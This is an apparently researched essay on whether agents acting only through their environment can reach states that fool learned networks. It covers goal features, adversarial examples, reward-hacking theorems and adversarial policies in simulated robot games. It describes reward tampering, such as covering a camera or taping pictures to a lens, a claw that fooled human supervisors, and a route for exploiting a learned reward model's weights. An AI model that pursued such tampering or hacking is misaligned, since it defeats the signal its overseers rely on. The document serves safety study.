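# Can an agent that only acts reach the inputs that fool a learned network?

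## Learned goals, fooling inputs, and acting instead of editing

A neural network that has learned to recognise something from examples can also respond when the thing is absent. Researchers first studied this error in programs that label photographs, where anyone who can edit the pixels can cause it almost at will. Networks now also control agents, systems that act in an environment, such as a robot in a building, a player in a video game, or a program working on a computer. An agent usually can't edit the pixels. It moves, pushes or types, the environment changes according to its own rules, and the network receives the resulting image. It is an open question in AI safety how far those rules keep an agent from reaching inputs that fool a network, whether an opponent's or its own.

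### A cleaning robot and its surroundings

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a catalogue of research problems, uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example, and this section does the same. The robot here has a camera, wheels and a vacuum. The *state* of its environment is the full condition of the office at a given moment, including the crumbs under the desks and the robot's own position. The robot has no direct access to the state. It receives an *observation*, here a camera picture, which covers part of the office and may contain noise. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, by which it chooses actions based on what it observes. The *environment dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows from a given state and given actions. For example, turning the wheels moves the robot forward unless a table leg is in the way, and the vacuum picks up crumbs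 but not coffee stains.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the arrangement into two equations. With the notation slightly simplified, they read:

next state = M(present state, action, chance)

next observation = O(next state, sensor noise)

M stands for the dynamics, which the agent usually does not know, and O for the sensors. The action appears only in the equation for the state, so the robot can affect the picture only through the office. In *input editing*, somebody directly changes what the network observes, without going through the environment.

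The same picture can come from many different states. A view of a door, for example, could come from many places in a building. A robot facing the clean half of a room would receive the same picture if the other half were filthy. Even a better network could not tell these two cases apart, because the picture doesn't contain the information. Research on fooling inputs mostly concerns more surprising errors, where a network misreads a picture that a person would read correctly.

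### Goals that attach to a feature

A *goal feature* is a learned quantity inside an agent's network that tracked a property of the world during training and that the agent acts to increase. For example, the robot's network might contain a quantity that rises when the floor in view is clean, and the robot might act to increase it.

At least one real network contains something close to this. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent that had learned to find a piece of cheese in mazes. About halfway through its network, they looked at 32,768 activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from picture to move. These form 128 small grids, and in 11 of them high values marked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 grids with values from another maze. This changed the agent's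 preferred move at a fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When they set a single activation to a high value by hand, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze, even though no cheese was there. But it sometimes ignored the edited value, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the real cheese steered it better than any edit they tried.

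The evidence from language models is newer and needs more caveats. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that navigated a grid towards a goal square. The researchers could decode roughly where the agent and the goal were from the model's activations, and its moves broadly agreed with the decoded map. When they placed a key in some grids that had no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that strayed from the best route led towards the key. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that writes code and located 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to later text) whose output encodes the next step of a task before the model starts to write it. Copying that output from a Python program into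 a C++ one triggered the same step in C++ in up to 96% of trials. But the steps came from the prompt, and on the researchers' account the model keeps re-reading them there, which is different from having a lasting goal of its own. Arghal and colleagues add that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. "Goal feature" therefore fairly describes what Mini and colleagues found, but for most other agents it is a working assumption.

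A robot with a goal over the state of the world picks actions that it expects to leave the floor clean, while one with a goal over the feature picks actions that it expects to leave the feature high. In training, both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, so that behaviour cannot show which goal the robot has. The goals lead to different behaviour in a *false activation*, which is a case where a learned feature, value estimate or reward is high although the property it tracked is absent. (A value estimate is a network's forecast of how well things will go, and a learned reward is a network's score of an agent's behaviour, used to train the agent.) For example, if the floor is filthy and the feature is at its maximum, a robot with a goal over the floor still has work to do, but a robot with a goal over the feature does not. A *fooling state* is an environment state whose observation makes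 a given network err badly, by a false activation or by a blunder.

An agent can reach such a state in several ways. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical diamond-collecting agent that, in effect, tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. The same paper distinguishes such tampering from a plainer case, in which the sensors work as intended but the agent visits a state that the reward function wrongly scores high. For the cleaning robot, that might be an arrangement of dust, shadow and floor polish that a person would call dirty at a glance but the network scores as spotless. Taping a picture to a lens works through the environment,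 just as sweeping does, so it counts as acting rather than input editing.

One possible remedy is to define the goal over everything the robot has gathered about the office, including its memory, rather than over the latest camera frame alone. A robot that has a record of covering its own lens has reason to discount what the camera then shows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* accepts this remedy only if the part of the system that scores the robot's beliefs interprets them accurately. Otherwise the agent may be able to enter belief states that are scored wrongly, and the false activation would then come from its beliefs instead of from the camera image.

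At least one false success of this kind has come about through action alone, without anyone editing the camera image. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a robot claw trained with human feedback to grab a ball. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. However, this fooled people, so the case does not show how easily the same trick would fool a learned feature.

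A false activation also differs from a goal that was wrong all along, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal and reaches it has not been deceived about anything. In training, the maze agent's cheese was always in the top right corner region, and the trained agent often heads for that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provided the first explicit examples of this failure, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, and treats it as a category with its own causes.

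### Fooling inputs made by editing

The first fooling inputs for deep networks were edited photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. They always found one that a person could hardly see, and many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had been trained differently. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a faster method, which works out the direction of change in each pixel that increases the network's error more, then shifts every pixel slightly that way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images without starting from a photograph. The images mean nothing to a person, but networks label them as digits or familiar objects with 99.99%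 confidence, a very clear case of false activation. When digit-reading networks were retrained to reject these images, newly evolved ones still fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They altered the images from Atari games before the policy received them. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. In Pong, one of their edits amounted to painting a fake ball below the real one. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, also found that very small changes easily fool such policies. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is, and one recent paper on image networks states its result in its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small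 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Why acting is a different matter

All of these attackers could write directly to the network's input. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out that such access is unusual. A driver can change the camera image in the next car by moving their own, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or erase a building from the image. A trader can place orders that appear in other traders' data feeds, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, Gleave (2020) calls direct access to another agent's sensors "rarely possible".

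An editor has much more freedom than an agent that only acts. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and an editor can change each number separately. A player can change them only through the game's controls. In the largest grid that Arghal and colleagues used, which has 15 by 15 squares, the agent can move in four directions. There are about a trillion sequences of twenty moves, but they lead to at most 225 positions. If a network is correct on all 225 positions, no sequence of moves will fool it.

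A robot that can move furniture, switch lamps on and off and spread dust around an office can produce far more states than an agent in a grid, too many for anyone to check a network on all of them. Restricting the inputs doesn't always make a network harder to fool, either. Nguyen and colleagues ran two kinds of search against a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. One could set every pixel independently, and it reached a median confidence of about 22% across the 1,000 object classes after 20,000 rounds. The other used a generator that tends to produce regular images, with symmetries and repeated motifs, and it reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. This second search found features the network relied on, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. How easily an agent can fool a network therefore depends on which inputs the environment leaves available, and the number it excludes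 is a poor guide. Actions alone can be enough in some settings, since Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat simulated robots largely by how they positioned their own bodies.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about an agent that acts to raise a goal feature can now be set out as an argument.

1. Fooling inputs exist for the goal feature: some observations make it high although the property it tracked is absent.
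2. Some of these inputs are reachable: some sequence of the agent's permitted actions brings about, with non-zero probability, a state that produces one.
3. A search over actions finds them, whether training does the searching by trial and error or the agent does it by planning.
4. The agent steers towards them.

The robot can reach a false activation this way only if all four conditions hold. It then ends up in a dirty office with its "floor is clean" feature high.

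A post on the Alignment Forum, *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, describes almost exactly this route for an agent with a learned reward. The agent gets read access to the reward network's weights, uses gradient descent (repeated small adjustments in whichever direction raises the score) to find states with extremely high reward, and then looks for action sequences that lead to them. As an analogy for such states, the post notes that when researchers optimise a picture until an image classifier finds it as dog-like as possible, the result is not a picture of a dog. The last stage assumes that suitable action sequences exist, which is premise 2. The post mostly raises other objections. More powerful networks might become robust enough, though they would have to generalise across the whole space of inputs and not only near the training examples, or the highest-scoring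 states might turn out to be good ones.

Premise 1 has the longest record, but most of it concerns the labels that image networks give. Mini and colleagues raised their goal feature by intervening inside the network, and did not look for an input that would do the same. Extending the premise to goal features is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Premise 3 will probably become easier to satisfy as agents improve. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the dynamics and a learned reward. They observe that if the reward is biased, a better model of the dynamics could make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Premise 4 depends on whether an agent would want to fool itself, which is a dispute more about goals than about environments.

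What follows focuses mainly on premise 2. A defence that relies on weak search lasts only until the search improves, and one that relies on the agent's good aims assumes what is in doubt. If premise 2 is false, neither weakness matters, because there is no suitable sequence of actions for even a very intelligent agent to find. The definition of reachability is broad, however. It includes states that require dust to settle by luck into one exact pattern, which the agent has almost no hope of reaching in practice. In such cases the real obstacle is premise 3. Protection by dynamics also depends on which actions are permitted. The cleaning robot could bring about states with an arm and a colour printer that it could not with only wheels and a vacuum.

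## What it takes for dynamics to protect a network

Let R be the set of states the agent can reach from a given start, and let E be the set of states that fool a given network. Premise 2 is true if R and E share at least one state. Giving the cleaning robot new equipment changes R, and retraining its network changes E.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents a formal model close to E. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, which is the one the agent receives. In a corrupt state the two differ. In the paper's example, a house robot learns that it receives the maximum observed reward if it stands in the shower, because the sensor that measures its reward then malfunctions. The model treats broken sensors, software bugs and misjudgements alike. The cause of the error doesn't affect reachability, which depends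 only on whether the robot can get into the shower.

Someone who edits inputs can ignore R. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the attacker knows the true state at each step and shows the agent a false one within a fixed distance of it. The agent picks its action from the false observation, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. The false observation may describe a situation that could never arise, and it lasts only one step unless the attacker edits again. An agent that only acts has to move the environment itself into E, but the resulting state then lasts until something changes it.

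### Four ways to be protected

Dynamics could keep an agent away from false activations by making them unreachable, unlikely, or hard to find by searching, or by tying the feature to the real property. Each of these protections fails under different conditions.

*Exclusion* means that no state of E lies in R. Suppose the robot's network wrongly reports a clean floor only when the camera looks straight down at a certain carpet from ceiling height. A robot on wheels never reaches that height, however capable it is and however long it runs. But exclusion has to hold for every state in R, and a proof for today's robot does not cover the same robot on a lift.

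*Low probability* protects a network when the agent can reach a fooling state only by luck, but the protection is strong only if the agent cannot keep its partial successes. Suppose one puff of air scatters 20 crumbs at random over 10 tiles, and the network misreads the floor only if every crumb lands on the tile assigned to it. The chance is 1 in 10²⁰ per puff, so at one puff a second the robot would wait about three trillion years on average. If the robot can blow on one crumb at a time and leave the others in place, it needs about ten puffs per crumb, or 200 in all.

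*Search cost* protects when the right actions would certainly work but the agent doesn't know them. Say a poster of a spotless floor is in a cupboard whose lock has four buttons and a 20-press code, and any wrong press resets the lock. Pressing buttons at random takes about 1.5 trillion presses on average to open it. If a light stays green as long as the presses so far are correct, the agent can work out the code one press at a time, in at most 650 presses. Learned features often provide a similar hint because they take graded values, so a slightly more convincing floor may score slightly higher.

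As a step in one of their proofs, Everitt and colleagues give a general upper bound on the average time a random search takes. Let D be the longest expected travel time between any two states by the best route. An agent that picks among A actions at random then needs at most 4D·A^(2D) steps on average to reach any given state. With four actions and D = 10, the bound is 44 trillion steps. A random walk across an open floor is far quicker, but the bound grows exponentially with D, so a state that an agent with a map could reach in ten steps can be practically out of reach for one without.

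*Coupling* means that every available way to get a high feature value also brings about the real property. The clearest examples come from strategic classification, the study of people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), a student raises a test score by studying, which also improves the student's knowledge. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response improvement if it causes a positive change in the target (knowledge, in the student's case), and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the target.

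The cleaning robot could get a picture of bare floorboards from a clean floor or from a dirty one with a photograph laid over it. If its only tool is a vacuum, it has to clean the floor to produce that picture. This is technically a special case of exclusion, because E doesn't include states in which the floor is clean. It deserves its own name because the agent does obtain its high feature value, and searching harder for one makes the office cleaner.

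Coupling is also hard to guarantee. *Gaming Helps!* reports an earlier result that designing incentives for real improvement is at least as hard as causal inference (working out what causes what). In the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), which includes both improvement and manipulation, the region that counts as manipulation depends on the classifier. A route that was not manipulation under one network may therefore become manipulation under its successor, even if the environment and the agent's tools stay the same.

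### When the victim is part of the dynamics

So far, the robot has been the only agent in its office. Most experiments on fooling by action involve two agents, an attacker and a victim. In those experiments, R also depends on the victim.

Gleave and colleagues describe the situation as a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on the present state and on what both players do. Write a for the attacker's action, b for the victim's action, and P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s′ follows state s. The victim's policy π is frozen, so in state s it takes action b with a fixed probability π(b | s). Summing over everything the victim might do gives the transitions that the attacker faces:

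P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left, and it drops out of the attacker's expected payoff in the same way. The attacker now faces a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, with the victim's policy as part of the environment's transitions. If the victim has a memory, the state s has to include its contents. According to Gleave and colleagues, freezing the victim is a realistic assumption because operators of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then stop training it.

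To see the effect of the sum, suppose a victim robot at a doorway steps left onto a wet floor with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. An attacker that only waits brings about the state "victim on the wet floor" with probability 0.9. That probability comes from the victim's policy, not from the rules of the game. If the victim never stepped left, the attacker could bring about that state under the same rules only if it could push the victim.

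The victim's own moves can help build the state that fools it, as when a Go engine places most of the stones in the ring-shaped group it later loses. The attacker needs only enough influence to make the victim's ordinary behaviour lead to such a state. R is therefore larger than you would expect from the attacker's own powers alone.

The victim's policy can also shrink R by ruling out states that the rules allow. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to an experiment by Lan and colleagues on KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. Lan and colleagues added two chosen moves to a board, which made KataGo play badly when it examined fewer than 50 positions per move. But the network's input includes the recent moves, and the edited record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor-looking move. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker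 who could force KataGo to play such a move could simply force it to resign.

Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly does not know P′, because the victim's policy is a black box, so Gleave and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to learn by trial and error. An attacker with a private copy of the victim can do this unobserved, which removes much of the protection that the need to search would otherwise give. An agent that acts to raise its own goal feature, by contrast, may have no second player whose mistakes help it.

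### How quickly reachable states add up

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent has 4 actions and takes T steps, and every sequence of actions ends in a different state, so there are 4^T end states. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 fools the network, and that each end state is an independent draw. The chance that at least one of them fools it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(4^T)

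| Steps (T) | End states | Expected fooling states | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6.6 | 99.9% |

Adding five steps raises the chance that some sequence reaches a fooling state from remote to nearly certain. Improving the network so that fooling inputs are four times rarer offsets only one extra step. If 1 input in a trillion fooled the network, at least one 22-step sequence would still almost certainly reach a fooling state, but finding it by blind trial would take about a trillion attempts, compared with about 10,000 in the original case. In this model, as sequences get longer, the dynamics soon stop excluding fooling states, and the network is then protected only by the number of attempts needed to find one.

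The result depends on two assumptions. One is that different sequences of moves end in different states. This is mostly false in the 15-by-15 grid described earlier, which has only 225 positions. If each position has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the network, the chance that any of them does is about 2%, however many moves the agent makes.

The other assumption, independence, can fail in either direction. Reachable states often resemble each other. If the 65,536 end states fell into groups of 1,000 near-identical pictures, and each group fooled the network either entirely or not at all, they would amount to about 66 independent draws, and the chance would drop from 99.9% to about 0.7%. Training matters too. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play, in which an engine trains against itself, will already have found the easy exploits and made the engine immune to them. The states an agent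 reaches most easily would then be the ones where the network is least likely to err, and a rate measured over all possible inputs would overstate the danger.

But errors can also cluster in states that an agent can reach. Suppose the error rate is 1 in 10,000 over all inputs but 1 in 100 in an unusual region of the environment that training rarely covered. If an agent there can reach 64 states in three steps, the chance that at least one of them fools the network is 47%, compared with 0.6% at the overall rate. An attacker has good reason to look for such a region, and may find one more easily if it controls more of the numbers that the victim observes.

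Error and reachability are also linked when a victim chooses moves by its own value estimate, because it prefers positions it rates highly, including some it overrates. When the network's error is a falsely high value estimate, the victim therefore tends to move towards the positions that cause it, and the sum over π(b | s) gives extra weight to the transitions that lead there. The same applies to an agent that plans towards states where its goal feature is high. No general argument shows whether this tendency outweighs the effect of training, so the calculation cannot replace experiments on real networks.

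### What the inevitability theorems assume

Two formal results show that optimising an imperfect target or an imperfect model almost always leaves room for failure, though they may not settle whether dynamics can protect a network. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect substitute that the agent receives. The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a person cares equally about three rooms but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs.

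That second proxy is safe only because the robot chooses from a short list of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is hackable whenever the set of policies contains an open subset (roughly, some policy together with all those that differ from it slightly in their action probabilities), with two uninteresting exceptions. Either one reward gives every policy the same value, which they call *trivial*, or both rank all policies identically, which they call *equivalent*. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open subsets.

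*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) extends the result from rewards to dynamics. A world model is an agent's learned approximation of how its environment changes. Two transition models are *exploitable* if, with the reward held the same, there are two policies whose order by value under one model is reversed under the other. The paper proves that if a policy set contains an open subset, any two transition models that are non-trivial and not equivalent on that set are exploitable. The proof applies to value functions in general, so the earlier theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

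Because tiny reversals may not matter in practice, the same paper defines a tolerance. A pair of models is ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the greatest total variation distance between the models' next-state distributions, taken over all states and actions. (This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two models assign to any set of next states.) Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that each step's reward carries relative to the step before. The *safe horizon* is

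H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For any two distinct models and any ε above 0, no policy set makes the pair ε-exploitable if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H. The bound is tight, since for any longer horizon some pair of models with the same δ is ε-exploitable. For example, with a model error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the full reward for one step, H is 11. Reducing δ a hundredfold raises H to 101.

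Here, "safe" means only that errors in the world model don't mislead a planner about which policy earns more of a given reward. The safe horizon becomes infinite as δ goes to zero, but a better model can make matters worse when the goal itself is faulty, as Ngo and colleagues observed. An inaccurate model could even prevent a false activation by sending the robot after a fooling state that never occurs in the real office.

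More important for premise 2, both papers assume that the environment has finitely many states and that all of them are reachable. The role of this assumption is easy to see from how a policy earns its value. Each policy visits each combination of state and action some expected number of times, with later visits discounted, and its value is the sum of reward times visits. The difference between a policy's proxy value and its true value is therefore

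Σ (proxy reward − true reward) × (discounted visits)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. A state that no policy can reach has zero visits and contributes nothing. If a learned reward is wrong only in E, and no state of E is reachable, this difference is zero for every policy. Proxy and true reward then rank all policies identically, and the pair is unhackable however absurd the proxy is in the states that the agent never enters. Skalse and colleagues need the assumption at a specific point in their proof, where they recover a policy from its visit counts. They note that changing what a policy does in a state it never visits leaves those counts as they were.

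Deleting the unreachable states from the description of the environment would make the assumption hold automatically, but the theorem would then apply only to errors in the remaining states. It shows that if a proxy is nontrivial and its errors on reachable states change the ranking of policies at all, some pair of policies is ranked in reverse. Premise 2 concerns whether a trained network makes such errors. The theorem takes them as a condition, so it cannot be used as evidence for that premise. Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked, since an agent in training might never come across the policies in question.

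Likewise, a world model that is right about every reachable state and wildly wrong about the rest still assigns every policy its correct value. The safe-horizon formula is too cautious in that case, because δ is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent cannot reach.

The assumption is even more visible in an earlier negative result by Everitt and colleagues. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst case, both can lose nearly everything, even when only two states are corrupt. With 100 possibly corrupt states, the long-run loss is 0.99 per step, where the best possible reward is 1. The theorem covers environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. They acknowledge that these conditions usually don't hold outside toy problems, and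 chose them to make the failure more striking. But dynamics protect a network least when the agent can move easily. The environment in their proof has one action for each risky state, which takes the agent there immediately from any other state, so the house robot would always be one step from the shower.

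## Adversarial policies in simulated robot games

Gleave and colleagues were the first to show that an agent can fool a well-trained opponent through its own movements alone. They used four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the first to fall loses. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, so an opponent controls part of the victim's input, but only by moving its own body.

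A team at OpenAI had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Such training should already have removed the easy exploits. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, which turned the game into a one-player problem for the attacker. They then trained an adversarial policy against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps to favor actions that brought more reward than expected. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It could play against the victim but had no access to the victim's weights or activations. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

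### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It drops into a contorted heap, and the runner falls over without touching it. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker from OpenAI's set. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground, and it wins more often than the normal goalkeepers against most kickers.

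In sumo, a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule of the sumo games so that a player lost if it fell before its opponent had touched it. Under OpenAI's original rule, such a game ended in a tie, so an adversary could not have won by making its victim fall from a distance.

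### What the controls rule out

The victims had only faced standing opponents, so they might have failed against any unusual opponent, not just one lying on the floor. To test this, the researchers had them play against one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to make the victims lose those games. In Kick and Defend, however, these opponents won 30% to 50% of games. A goalkeeper that stays near the goal wins whenever the kicker misses, so even a motionless one can win many games if its unusual behavior makes the kicker play badly. The results from that game are therefore weaker evidence that the adversary had found a specific weakness.

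The most informative control was a masked victim. Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observations with fixed values typical of the start of a game. This edits the victim's input, but to test an explanation rather than to attack. The mask doesn't change the simulated physics, so if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, it should have kept winning. Instead, the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary that had beaten the sighted runner 86% of the time. Against a normal blocker, the mask hurt the runner, and the blocker's share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. The runner's view of its opponent therefore helps it in ordinary games but makes it fall against the adversary. The pattern is clearest in You Shall Not Pass, though the researchers report a similar trend in the other games.

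Extra information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected result. The runner's losses also show that the players in this game have no single ranking, because the sighted runner does better against one blocker and the blind runner does better against another. Self-play works best when a policy that beats its training partners also beats everyone they would beat. Gleave suggests that self-play may have left these weaknesses in place because the game lacks such a ranking.

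Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, ran the reverse test and hid the victim from the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker that could not see the runner won 1% of games instead of 38%. A blocker trained by the method of Gleave and colleagues dropped only from 56% to 48%. It hardly needs to respond to the runner, so a nearly fixed routine of movements is enough to reach a state that fools the runner in about half of games. In Sumo Humans, however, an adversary trained by the same method fell from winning 22% of games to none when it could not see its opponent.

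### What happens inside the victim

Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 activations from the victims' networks at each time step. They fitted a mixture model, a sum of 20 bell-shaped distributions, to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations from games against other opponents were under that model. Activations from games against the adversary were the least probable, which means the network was working off-distribution, on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

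But activations from the random opponent were only slightly more probable than those from the adversary, and in You Shall Not Pass the random opponent almost never wins. Unusual activity therefore can't be the whole explanation for the adversary's success. Normal opponents can also score as unusual on this measure. In Sumo Humans, normal opponents other than the one used to fit the model produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's.

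A second analysis used t-SNE, a method that draws points with many coordinates on a flat map and tries to keep similar points close together. For one victim in Kick and Defend, the victim's activations against the adversary, the random opponent and a normal opponent formed clearly separate groups, and those against the adversary were the most widely scattered. Neither analysis identifies a particular feature that responded falsely. The runner's network might contain a feature for "opponent about to hit me" that increases when the adversary lies in a heap on the floor, or the unusual joint positions might make many activations slightly wrong. The experiment is strong evidence that an opponent can cause blunders by acting, but only indirect evidence that it can falsely activate a known feature, which is the evidence required for the argument about goal features.

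### Does the number of dimensions explain the weak results?

The attack did worst in Sumo Ants, as Gleave and colleagues had expected. Earlier work on classifiers had found that inputs with more dimensions (more separate numbers) are easier to attack, so they hypothesized that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers in the victim's observation. An ant's joint positions make up 15 of those numbers and a humanoid's make up 24, and the adversary won far less often with the ants.

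The ants and humanoids in this comparison differ in much more than the count. Four legs are presumably steadier than two, and the ant and humanoid victims had different habits. The count also cannot explain the spread within Sumo Humans, where three victims faced adversaries with the same 24 numbers and lost 88%, 62% and 45% of games. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary has the same kind of body but may lie down. Lying down ends a sumo game, so the adversary cannot reach any state in which it sprawls on the floor and play continues. The dynamics did give two of the three victims some protection, by ruling out a whole type of posture while the number of joints stayed the same.

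Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer to a direct test. They used a game called Simple Push, in which two agents move on a plane with two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out. The standard attack found no adversarial policy in the plain version. The researchers then added a channel through which the agents could send each other one of 50 tokens. The attack now succeeded, even though the tokens have no effect on how anything moves.

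This supports the hypothesis, but the number of added dimensions may matter less than the sender's freedom to choose any token at any moment, regardless of balance, momentum or position. Each token appears in the victim's observation as a list of 50 numbers with one switched on, so the channel adds 50 dimensions but only 50 possible messages per step. Letting the attacker choose freely among them is close to giving it a small part of the input to edit.

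The adversary's role also mattered. Adversaries that played the defender earned almost twice as much as the defender trained by self-play, while adversaries that played the aggressor needed about 20 million steps to match the ordinary aggressor. Czempin and Gleave conjecture that this is because the aggressor has to watch the defender to learn where the target is, which gives the defender a chance to mislead it. The difference may therefore depend on how much the victim relies on what it sees of its opponent. Dimension does not explain it, because both roles had the same channel.

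In their other game, Laser Tag, players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. The game has far fewer dimensions than the robot games and no added channel, but the attack still worked. Victims had trained for 25 million steps, and adversaries overtook them after fewer than 15 million on average. Results varied a lot, and some victims resisted the attack. Having fewer dimensions therefore did not reliably protect these victims.

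How a game is scored also matters. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) changed the attack so that the adversary maximises its own expected reward minus the victim's. Bui and colleagues kept that aim and added a network that learns to imitate the victim and predicts its next action for the adversary. They compared the methods over 1,000 games each. The table gives the share of games that the opponent won, with the share won or tied in brackets.

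| Game | Normal opponent | Attack rewarded for wins only | Attack on the difference in reward | Difference plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

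The wins-only column shows the method of Gleave and colleagues. Its 56% in You Shall Not Pass is well below the 86% they reported. They reported the best of five training runs, which may explain part of the gap.

In Sumo Ants, the newer methods almost never win, but they avoid defeat in about 80% of games. This can be explained by how the adversary is rewarded. A tie is as bad as a loss for an adversary rewarded only for winning. But if the adversary's reward is the difference between its own reward and the victim's, and both players get the same reward for a tie, then a tie is worth zero, halfway between a win and a loss. Under that scheme, an adversary that rarely wins does best by tying. Bui and colleagues add that ties are easy to get in this game because the victim often jumps to the ground without touching its opponent.

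That description matches OpenAI's original rule, which scores an untouched fall as a tie. Many of the ties in the table for Sumo Humans could also be falls that Gleave and colleagues would have counted as wins. But scoring isn't the whole explanation, because their own adversaries did poorly in Sumo Ants even under the more generous rule. In Sumo Humans, better training methods raised wins from 22% to 72% with the same body and rules, so some of the protection that the first experiments seemed to show must have come from weak search.

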